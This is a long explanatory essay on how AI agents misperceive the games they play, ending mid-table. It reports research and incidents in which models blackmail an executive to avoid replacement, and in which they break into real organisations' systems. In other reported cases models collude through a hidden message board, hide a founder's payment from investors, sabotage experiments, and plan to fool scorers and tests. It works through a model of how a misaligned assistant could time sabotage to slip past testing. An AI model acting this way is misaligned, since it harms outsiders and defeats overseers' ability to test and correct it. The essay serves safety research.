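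The approaching end can also affect play gradually. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents built on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource or choose how much to produce. In the formula they fitted to the agents' choices, the weight an agent gives to the others' payoffs shrinks in proportion to the rounds remaining and reaches zero in the last one. When they left the number of rounds out of the instructions, the agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play. They report that the results were unstable and depended heavily on the model, but give no figures.

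### A game that one attack can end

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studies a game in which two agents choose each period whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ends the game immediately, so the victim can't retaliate in the next round as it could in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes are attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

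Each of four models played 20 games against a copy of itself under each set of instructions. Some instructions described the number of periods as unknown and others gave it as exactly ten. The software stopped every game after ten periods at most, so only the agents' information differed.

| What the agents knew about the length | Games that ended in an attack | Attacks in the first period |
|---|---|---|
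| Nothing | 52 of 80 | 51 |
| Exactly ten periods | 80 of 80 | 60 |

Claude Sonnet changed most, from no attacks in 20 games to attacks in all 20. Only one of the 80 attacks in the games with a known end came in the tenth period, so the agents weren't just waiting for the last chance to gain. They used backward induction in about 27% of their written reasons in these games, compared with 1% when the length was unknown.

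Whether backward induction recommends an immediate attack depends on the payoffs, which Chupilkin's instructions didn't fully specify. They ranked the four outcomes but gave them no numbers, and left open whether payoffs from peaceful periods add up. Suppose they do, and the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both agents should attack in the tenth period. But in the ninth, an agent that attacks alone gets 4, while one period of peace followed by a mutual attack gives it 3 + 2 = 5. Peace until the last period can then be an equilibrium. If the outcomes are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead, attacking alone in the ninth period gives 5 and waiting gives 3 + 1 = 4, so peace unravels from the start. It also unravels if only the final outcome counts.

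The experiment is strong evidence that announcing an end changed how these models played, but weaker evidence that they solved the game correctly. Some payoffs were missing, so an agent had to fill them in before it could reason backwards from the known end. If it was wrong about how the payoffs added up, it could reason perfectly and still attack too soon.

### An end that nobody had announced

Researchers can also be wrong about the game they have set up. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study of seven models, which included 400 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first version described games of 7 to 15 rounds in which the players knew the maximum. It compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of defection in every round.

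When the researchers checked the software, they found that every game had lasted 15 rounds, but the instructions had shown the models only the current round number and nothing about the game's length. Backward induction starts from a known last round, so the researchers withdrew the comparison. Cooperating could have been an equilibrium if the models thought another round was likely enough, so the high rate of cooperation doesn't show that the models failed to reason about the end.

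A second error made models appear to cooperate less as the games went on. Some models used up their word limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by Kimi K2 Thinking. The recorded cooperation rate fell to 76% in later rounds, but among actual answers it stayed between 89% and 95% throughout. Readers of the first version could easily have concluded that models were defecting because the end was near, even though the players didn't know when the games would end.

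Researchers should judge play against the game the players perceived. Chupilkin's design helps because it changes the agents' information but not the game's actual length. Researchers can also repeat the odds of another round before every move, as in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), where the instructions for each round put them at 70%.

Players may expect a game to end at a particular point even if the instructions don't give one. In a version of Chupilkin's game with three agents and an unknown length, Claude Sonnet described period ten as a "natural focal point" for defecting, although nobody had told it that the game would stop there. It may have guessed that the game would end then because ten is a round number. A tester could look for such guesses by using the two-copy test described earlier and asking one copy how many rounds it expects.

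### When the task ends but the game goes on

An agent may know when its own task will end and still be wrong about when the game ends. The game ends at a terminal outcome, after which no player has a further move. A task, which AI researchers often call an episode, ends when the agent stops acting or its developers stop scoring it, even if players can still move.

| Event | Who can still act |
|---|---|
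| The purchasing agent signs a contract | The seller can choose what quality to ship, and either company can renew, complain or sue |
| An agent submits its answers to a test and receives a score | The testers can read its records, and its developers can retrain or withdraw it |
| An agent reaches its time limit during a negotiation | The seller can wait, and the company can send another agent |
| An agent attacks in Chupilkin's game | Nobody |

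In Feinberg's bakery example, the contract already existed when Bob saw the road works, and most of what mattered happened afterwards. In a game tree, more moves follow the signing. An agent that treats signing as the end of the tree leaves out those moves, and may never have considered that the other side could make one.

In the monthly orders example, suppose the company starts a new copy of the purchasing agent for each order and scores it on that order alone. For the copy, this month is the only round, so defecting gains 2 points whatever the seller does. But suppose the company has a 90% chance of another order after each month, from a seller that will never cooperate again after a defection. The company's expected total is 3 / 0.1 = 30 if its agents always cooperate, and 5 + 0.9 / 0.1 = 14 if they defect. The copy gains 2 points this month but leaves the company 16 points worse off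 overall.

The copy is right about its own task here, but it is a mistake to treat one running copy as the player, because the player with a future to protect is the company. An agent could make this mistake just by following its instructions. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round and ignore later ones, repeated play settled at the Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. Their experiment didn't involve agents that take over from one another, so applying the result to a series of purchasing agents is an inference.

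The opposite mistake is to treat an outcome that ends the interaction as one more step in it. A purchasing agent might walk away from the last lot of seals to pressure the seller, planning to return with a better offer the next day. If another buyer takes the lot that evening, a better offer will not reopen the sale.

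## How a wrong picture of the game can lead to unsafe behaviour

The purchasing agent that walked away from the last lot of seals harmed only its own company. An agent can also harm people who have no say in the deal. Suppose the seller had set that lot aside for a hospital, which needs the seals to repair its water pumps. The purchasing agent has not considered the seller's other customers. It offers to collect the seals today, and the seller agrees. The pump company saves $1,000 compared with buying elsewhere, but the hospital loses $3,000.

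The argument that such mistakes make AI agents unsafe has four steps:

- An agent chooses according to the game it perceives.
- That game can leave out somebody the choice affects, or stop before the harm occurs.
- The best action in the perceived game can therefore harm whoever is missing from it.
- Training in closed settings, which contain only the parties the developers put there, need not correct the mistake.

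Even if all four are true, they establish only that this kind of harm is possible. How often it happens is a separate question.

### How well the steps hold up

Agents seem to act on the game they perceive, with exceptions. Chupilkin's agents, for example, attacked more often once they knew when the game would end. But GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the odds of another round, even though it knew them. Correcting an agent's picture of the game won't help much if the agent acts from habit.

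It is harder to show that an agent has left somebody out of its picture of the game. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing his company. The model sent 11 investors a figure for the money left over. It then read files showing that the company's lawyer had not approved the figure and that the founder had paid himself $35,000. At the founder's request, it still wrote a reassuring reply to one investor and removed the payment from a list of the company's assets.

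In another run, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice because the figure was too low. In a third, it sent the notices, found stronger evidence of the payment, and later warned the investors not to rely on the notices. In the third run, the agent seems to have corrected its picture of the game and changed its behaviour. The first run is ambiguous because GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to hide a fraud. It may have missed the harm to the investors, or it may have noticed and carried on.

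Knowing about a missing party changes an agent's choice only if the agent gives that party enough weight. Let w be the weight the purchasing agent puts on the hospital's loss, compared with its own company's gain. If it knew about the hospital, taking the lot would be worth 10 − 30w, so it would refuse whenever w was above one third. An agent with w = 1/2 therefore does harm only because it doesn't know about the hospital, but an agent with w = 1/10 would do the same harm even if it knew. Mistakes about the game can also be harmless or even useful, as they were for Feinberg's two players who cooperated for nine rounds.

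Training rewards an agent for its results in the training environment. If that environment contains no hospital, a hospital's loss never lowers the agent's score, so training gives the agent no reason to ask about other customers. Developers can add only the missing parties they have thought of. As Schipper's work on self-confirming games showed, an agent can also stay mistaken indefinitely if its own choices never expose the mistake.

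Training can also make unsafe behaviour more common. After the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI reviewed how it had trained the main model involved. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent took control of parts of the machine outside its task, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that behaviour of this kind became more common over one of the training runs. Because the reward would be the same in either case, the agent might have learned a wrong picture of the game, in which everything it can reach is part of the game, or a bad aim, in which limits don't matter if the score is good.

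### Telling a wrong picture from a bad aim

An agent that takes the hospital's seals may understand the situation perfectly and not care about the harm. The obvious test is to correct its picture of the game and see whether its behaviour changes. Lynch and colleagues likewise ask whether each model missed the harm or recognised it and went ahead.

One correction isn't enough, since the agent may refuse for selfish reasons. If the hospital could sue the pump company for 15, even an agent with w = 0 would give up a saving of 10 to avoid the lawsuit. So a tester could extend the two-copy test to three copies, each given different information.

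| What the agent cares about | Nobody mentions the hospital | It learns of the hospital, which could sue | It learns of the hospital, which will never find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company and the hospital (w = 1/2) | Takes the lot | Refuses | Refuses |
| Only the company (w = 0) | Takes the lot | Refuses | Takes the lot |
| Only closing the deal | Takes the lot | Takes the lot | Takes the lot |

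Only the agent in the top row becomes safe once it knows who else is affected. A message promising that nobody will find out sounds a lot like a test, and the agent may respond to the apparent test rather than to the promise.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* provides the best-known evidence for bad aims. Researchers had 16 models handle email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model discovered that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers had closed off the other ways of stopping him, and they counted how often the model blackmailed him. The table shows results for some of the models, with 100 runs for each figure.

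| Model | Faces replacement by a model with opposing goals | Faces replacement by a model with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Because they controlled these conditions, the comparison shows what caused the behaviour in the simulation.

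Several models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead, so ignorance doesn't explain their behaviour well. In a commentary on the study, the legal research group LawAI argues that the transcripts show something like a guilty mind rather than an innocent mistake. In a more extreme scenario, the model could leave the executive to die by cancelling an emergency alert. To exclude models that had misunderstood the scenario, the researchers first ran a version in which the model had no conflict with him, and dropped any model that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time. Seven of the ten remaining models cancelled it in more than half of the runs in which he was about to replace them.

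Some of the models also had a wrong picture of the game. A few doubted that their replacement really had the same goals, and others cited rules that didn't exist. Anthropic couldn't tell how much a drive for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up each contributed to the blackmail. In another scenario, models leaked secret documents to someone who claimed, without evidence, to work for a rival firm.

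Giving a model instructions is a poor way to test whether a wrong picture of the game caused its unsafe behaviour, because instructions can also change that picture. When researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, among other rules, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. The rules added no facts about who would suffer, but they did tell the model more about what its principal wanted, which is also part of the game.

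A newer result more directly suggests bad aims. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware of crossing a line as it did so.

### Tests that look real and real settings that look like tests

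Tests are the hardest case because the tester is also a player and can still act after the agent has finished. An agent that treats a test as a self-contained puzzle leaves both the tester and that later move out of its picture of the game. An agent that recognises the tester as a player has a reason to behave well during the test, however it would behave elsewhere.

Testers hope an agent will mistake a test for a real setting. If it believes the emails and executives in the test are real, its behaviour is better evidence of what it would do in an actual company. Nobody gets hurt as long as the people it threatens are fictional and the test has no connection to the outside world.

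The opposite mistake, treating a real interaction as a simulated one, can hurt real people. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic traced the incidents to six of 141,006 runs and explained that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise (quoted in Willison, 2026). It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

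The testers had given the agents a wrong picture of the game. The models were aware of the organisations but believed they were fictional, so the error was a false belief rather than unawareness. This is probably the clearest known case of AI agents harming outsiders because they were mistaken about who was in the game.

Misperception doesn't explain everything. In one incident, a real business happened to use the website address of the fictional target. Digital Citizen's *Claude Hacked Three Real Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that in some runs Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the business might be real, but continued because it judged that the business was probably part of the exercise. That judgement wasn't enough to justify continuing when the stakes were so uneven. If breaking into a real company is 100 times as bad as passing the test is good, an agent should stop once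 it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the company is real. An agent that continues at 10% gives too little weight to the harm to the company.

Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

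### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that somebody is testing it. In a version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider before acting whether it was in a test or in real use. It concluded that it was in a test in 64.8% of 500 runs and in real use in 21.4%. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it judged to be real, but in only 6.5% of those it judged to be tests.

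The difference is large, but it is only a correlation. Every run had the same instructions, and the experiment didn't control whether the model concluded that the situation was real. That belief may have made blackmail more likely. Or the model may have taken the whole story more seriously in some runs, which led to both the belief and the blackmail. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how it reached its decision.

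Lynch and colleagues found no such gap in a smaller set of runs. In a simulated research lab, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it had written that the situation might be a test, and in 4 of the other 8. They warn that these numbers are weak evidence either way and don't show that suspecting a test caused the sabotage.

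Researchers can also look for signs of suspicion inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. For every model, the best classifier would rank a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore carry information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but this doesn't prove that they use it when deciding what to do. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at detecting tests, but this correlation doesn't show how they behave.

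Recent system cards suggest that the problem is growing and partly hidden. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts the model's internal activity indicated that it suspected a test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words, and that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. These figures do not measure how suspecting a test affects the models' behaviour.

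To find out whether a model's belief affects its behaviour, researchers have to change the belief. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic suppresses the internal signs of suspicion and studies what happens. Because this is an experiment, it can test for a causal effect, although suppressing one kind of internal activity could also disturb others.

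### Testing as a game

A test is useful only if an agent's behaviour during it reveals something about how the agent will behave afterwards. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that tests will fail to do this unless testers allow for agents that plan around them. In an early example they give, Claude 3.7 was taking a biology test, and the documentation stated that a high score would prevent its release. The model planned to get some answers wrong, then suspected that the test's real purpose was to see whether it would cheat, and answered correctly.

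An AI system doesn't need to reason like this to defeat a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to prevent fast reproduction by checking for it at particular times. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly only during the checks.

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple model to show the effect of planning. A company has built a coding assistant and thinks there is an even chance that it is misaligned, meaning it wants to put security holes in the code it writes. The company gives the assistant 1,000 test tasks and, if it finds no deliberate holes, releases the assistant for 10,000 real ones. An aligned assistant always passes.

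Suppose a misaligned assistant doesn't plan and sabotages each task with a 1% probability. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so a pass would be excellent evidence of safety. But if the assistant plans and can recognise every test, it will behave well until release and then sabotage everything, so a pass would give the company no evidence of safety.

The more interesting case is an assistant that plans but can't tell tests from real tasks and doesn't remember earlier ones. It has to choose one probability p of sabotaging any task. If it gains 1 from each real task it sabotages and nothing otherwise, it wants to maximise

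(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The first part is the assistant's chance of passing, and the second is what it expects to gain after release. The slope is zero at p = 1/1,001, so the assistant sabotages about one task in a thousand and passes with probability (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Tasks it sabotages after release | Chance that an assistant is misaligned, given that it passed |
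|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't plan | 0.004% | 100 | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| Plans and recognises tests | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |
| Plans but can't recognise tests | 37% | About 10 | 27% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. In the bottom row, for example, it is 0.37 / (0.37 + 1). In that case, the tests catch most misaligned assistants and also restrain the ones they miss. In the model, if the assistant gains a thousandth as much from an honest real task as from a sabotaged one, its best plan is never to sabotage anything.

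Real tests probably fall somewhere in between, because an assistant may occasionally see something that could appear only in a test or only in real use. If real use is likely to contain clear signs that it is real, the assistant's best plan may be to behave well until it sees one. It would then pass every test, so adding more tests would not expose it. If tests are more likely to contain signs that they are tests, a task with no signs either way is probably real. The assistant may then sabotage such tasks, and the company can catch it when one of them turns out to be a test.

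The company may also fail to notice some kinds of harm. A misaligned assistant could then choose sabotage that looks like an honest mistake, and even perfectly realistic tests wouldn't expose it.

Giving agents a better picture of the game can make them safer or more dangerous, depending on their goals. Knowing about the hospital would help a well-meaning purchasing agent avoid harm, but a misaligned assistant that knew which tasks were tests could use that knowledge to choose when to cause harm.

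Kovařík and colleagues stress that these are toy models whose results may not hold in reality. They also answer several objections. To people who would rather wait for more evidence that AI systems scheme, they reply that scheming may be hard to detect and defences may take years to develop. They regard it as speculation that companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, as some people expect. Others think tests will be useless against superintelligent AI and will only create false confidence, but Kovařík and colleagues find the evidence for this far from conclusive.

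### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

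OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular software weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

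Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

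OpenAI hadn't actually implemented that check, according to Wijk and colleagues, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

| Question | The designers' assumption | The agents' belief | The reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the agents communicate? | No | Yes, once they found the message board | Yes |
| What did the scorer check? | The flag | The flag and how the agent got it | The flag |
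| Was Hugging Face part of the task? | No | No | No |

The designers' bigger mistake was about who the players were. They planned for separate agents, each working on its own task, but all the agents used a shared software service that didn't keep its users apart. An agent that had found the message board had a better understanding of who the players were than the people running the test did.

The designers had some warning of the possibility, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert on 27 June led staff to an earlier message board, and that they decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July OpenAI replaced the shared service, which erased the old messages, and then restarted the tests. By then it had evidence that agents could communicate, but it misjudged what they would do with the opportunity.

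Learning about the other players made the agents' behaviour worse. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. The board also gave them tools, assignments and encouragement, so knowing about the others may not have been enough to make them join. But the case shows that a more accurate picture of the players doesn't necessarily make an agent safer.

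The agents' main mistake was about the scorer, which checked only the flag. If they had known this, most would have lost their main reason to attack Hugging Face, though they would probably still have cheated.

The agents mostly behaved as if the score would end the game. Their transcripts contain many plans to fool the automated scorer but hardly any to fool people, even though people could still act after the scoring. Later that month, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. An agent whose picture of the game ended with the score would have had no reason to plan for that possibility.

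Some agents, however, treated the game as continuing after their own run. They risked ruining their chances of passing, and arranged for their findings to reach other agents after they had stopped. One described this as altruistic. Some already expected to fail, so they may not have been giving up much. Even so, a designer who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would have predicted their behaviour badly.

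### What the agents knew

None of these mistakes explains why the agents were willing to break into another company's systems. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts to see whether the agents understood what they were doing. Agents often acknowledged that their actions were outside the task, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of it. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

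The agents could also choose to respect a limit. One refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. Another suggested emailing a stranger to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after a third objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). Concerns like these rarely had much effect on the attack as a whole.

Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one. Some agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had nobody to tell, but they didn't look for a way to report. Others took their concerns to the message board and treated it as an authority. Perhaps the agents barely thought of people as able to help or stop them. This is the best remaining argument for misperception, but it is weak, because an agent with nobody to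 tell can still refuse to take part.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have made the agents' reasoning look too innocent. If so, the case that the agents had bad aims is stronger than the report suggests.

OpenAI describes the behaviour as misaligned. It also found that the system prompt and software it uses for customers could reduce the model's tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm. This result is encouraging, but it comes from changing the model's instructions and surroundings, and the agents in the incident already knew that they were out of bounds. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical review of the company's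 report, warns against mistaking a reduction in the symptoms of misalignment for a reduction in misalignment itself.

A cleaner experiment would change only what the agent is told about its situation. In a sealed environment, a researcher could tell some copies that the scorer checks only the flag, tell others that a person can take reports, and give a third group the original instructions. If the copies that knew about the scorer left other companies alone but still cheated, the wrong picture of the game would explain the choice of target and the bad goal would explain the cheating. Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the main model because they had no way to run it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers didn't either.

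## Ways to make players and outcomes better known

Telling the purchasing agent about the hospital corrects its information about one deal. In the next deal, its information may leave out someone else, and the pump company may not know about them either. Companies and marketplaces therefore need remedies that don't require them to list every omission.

| Remedy | What the agent or its principal doesn't know | What the remedy does |
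|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Who stands behind a counterpart | Ties an agent to its operator and to a permission |
| Disclosure | What the outcomes are or what they are worth | Brings out facts that only one side has |
| Robust contracts | What the hired agent is able to do | Limits how badly an unforeseen action can turn out |
| Bounded markets and asking first | Things that nobody has listed | Keeps mistakes small, or passes the decision to a person |

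### Proving who an agent works for

Information about an agent mostly comes from the agent itself. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents pass work to each other, every agent has a card that describes it. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an identity protocol, warns that these descriptions are self-declared, with no proof that they are accurate. When one agent hands a task to another, no mechanism checks that the first agent had the authority to do so.

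A digital signature can supply the proof. The pump company keeps a secret key, and anyone can use a matching public key to check that a message came from the holder of the secret key. The company signs a permission that lets its agent buy seals for at most $9,000 before the end of the month. The agent attaches the permission to an order, and the seller's software checks the signature, the date and the amount before accepting.

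Google's Agent Payments Protocol works in roughly this way, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). It ties the signed permission to a short code computed from the transaction's contents, so if somebody changes the price, the code no longer matches. It also returns a receipt. A protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises checkout for agents, and one from Visa lets merchants authenticate agents.

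Genuine permissions can still cause problems when an agent has copies. Suppose the company has $9,000 left to spend and two copies of its agent each place a $9,000 order at once. Each order is within the limit, but together they exceed it. *Provable Authority* proposes a system that first reserves the money against the company's total and then issues a credential that works only once.

Agents also hire other agents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials whose permissions can't grow as one agent passes them to the next. If the purchasing agent gave a shipping agent the right to spend $500, the shipping agent could pass on the right to spend $500 or less.

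How much a credential reveals about the players depends on what it identifies. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. In the earlier auction, the purchasing agent's best bid depended on whether the other four agents worked for four companies or for one. It could learn this from proof of delegated authority, if the proof named the company, but not from a certificate for each running process. Finding out whether the agents share a model is harder still, because developers' model documentation doesn't prove which model is running.

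A firm that can register three companies can still trade under three names. Each company would have a valid credential, and the purchasing agent would again count one price quote as three. A marketplace could demand proof of ownership or charge a deposit for every name. The deposit would have to exceed what a firm earns from an extra name, but a deposit that large might keep out small honest sellers.

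Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is also can't guarantee how the agent will behave.

### Where agent identity stood in 2026

By mid-2026 nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026). Otsuka and colleagues compared ten protocols, regulations and guidelines, and found none that covered an agent's identity from issuance to oversight. Checking that a running process is genuine was the most mature part. Existing methods could handle one step of delegation well, but not a chain of agents that each delegate to the next.

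Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that, in practice, only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys, which work like a password used by several programs. A seller or auditor who sees a shared key can't tell which agent acted.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still consulting. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out its draft ideas in February. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk on NIST's next steps. NIST has since argued that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. In September, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make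 agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the payment companies had begun to connect their separate systems.

Identity checks reduce privacy. If the purchasing agent shows the same identifier everywhere, sellers can share what they know and work out how urgently the pump company needs seals. The company could use a fresh credential for each deal that proves, without naming the company, that its agent has permission to pay. But a dishonest seller could use the same kind of credential to appear as several firms, so a marketplace has to give up some privacy to limit false names.

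They can also shut people out. A platform that sells its own shopping agent has a reason to turn rival agents away and claim that it is doing so for security. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests making platforms liable for this, and for refusing a certified agent without recording a reason. Certifiers would be liable for grossly negligent reviews. Strict checks may also miss the agents that most need checking. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a consultancy's briefing, points out that some agents sign their traffic, while others work inside the customer's own browser and may look exactly like the customer. A rule that turned away unsigned agents would stop an honest agent that lacked a signature, but not an agent that passed for a person.

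### Why silence usually gives a seller away

Even if the purchasing agent had known exactly who the seller was, it wouldn't have known about the clause that let the seller share its order records unless the seller pointed it out. Economists have a well-known argument that sellers will reveal even unflattering facts if buyers can verify what they are told. Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested where this argument fails.

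In the game, a seller has a good with quality 2 or 3 and either feature a or feature b. The buyer chooses how many units to buy at $4 each, and the seller keeps the whole price. The seller can be vague about the good but can't lie. The table gives the buyer's payoff in dollars.

| Units bought | Quality 2, feature a | Quality 2, feature b | Quality 3, feature b | Quality 3, feature a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
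| 1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

A fully informed buyer would buy one unit of the good in the first column, two in the second, three in the third and four in the last. A seller with the last kind therefore discloses this. A buyer who hears nothing can then rule that kind out, which gives a seller with quality 3 and feature b a reason to do the same. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues down to the worst kind, so a sceptical buyer concludes from silence that the good has quality 2 and feature a.

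Now suppose the buyer has never thought of the feature. He sees only quality, so his payoffs look to him like the two middle columns. A seller with the worst good tells him only that its quality is 2. The buyer buys two units expecting a payoff of $16 and gets $8, when one unit would have given him $14. He infers nothing from the seller's silence about the feature because he doesn't know there is a feature to disclose. If the feature makes a quality 3 good better, the seller will mention it, since the buyer will then buy four units instead of three. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper published the general theory in 2021.

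### What happened in the laboratory

Li and Schipper ran the game with 804 participants at universities in the United States and China. Everyone played 15 rounds in which goods differed only in quality. The feature appeared in round 16. In some sessions both sides learned about it. In others only the seller did, and she could choose whether to mention it. The table covers the cases where the good was of the worst kind.

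| | Both told about the feature | Only the seller told |
|---|---|---|
| The seller revealed the facts and the buyer responded correctly | 53% | 27% |
| The seller mentioned the feature | 79% | 70% |
| The buyer bought the best quantity, one unit | 63% | 29% |

The result in the first row matches the theory, but the other two rows show that it didn't happen for the reason the theory gives. In theory, sellers should not have mentioned the feature to unaware buyers, but 70% of them did. Many buyers then chose badly, and Li and Schipper conclude that being told about the feature confused them.

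The first row also overstates the contrast, because staying silent about the feature could count as revealing the facts when the buyer knew about it, but not when he didn't. The published counts behind that row are 78 of 146 and 36 of 132. The totals are exactly twice the number of sellers, so the counts seem to include both members of each pair. Halving them leaves the percentages unchanged, and the difference would still be hard to attribute to chance.

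Some sellers may not have noticed their advantage. After the first Chinese sessions, the researchers learned that sellers had overlooked the text saying that buyers were unaware. They made the text clearer, and the share of sellers who mentioned the feature fell from 11 of 13 to 20 of 32. The samples are small, but they suggest that sellers who understood their advantage were more willing to use it. A seller's AI agent that had read its instructions properly might be even more willing, although the experiment involved only people.

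Awareness isn't always enough for the buyer either. In laboratory experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that people failed to draw the right conclusion when sellers withheld information about quality.

A marketplace could require every seller to answer a fixed list of questions, including whether the seller may share the buyer's order records. The question makes the buyer aware of the possibility, so a blank answer would look suspicious. The list would cover only what its writers had thought of. Judging by the confused buyers, it should also explain how a bad answer could harm them.

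### When agents know too much about each other

Some facts are not worth revealing. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied what ten language models knew about each other's values and kept the rest of each market the same. In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers, all copies of one model, each submitted a single price. The rules matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. If the bid was at least as high as the asking price, the pair traded at the midpoint.

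Under coarse disclosure, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. Under full disclosure, they knew the exact values and costs. The table shows how much of the available gain five of the models achieved over 30 markets.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
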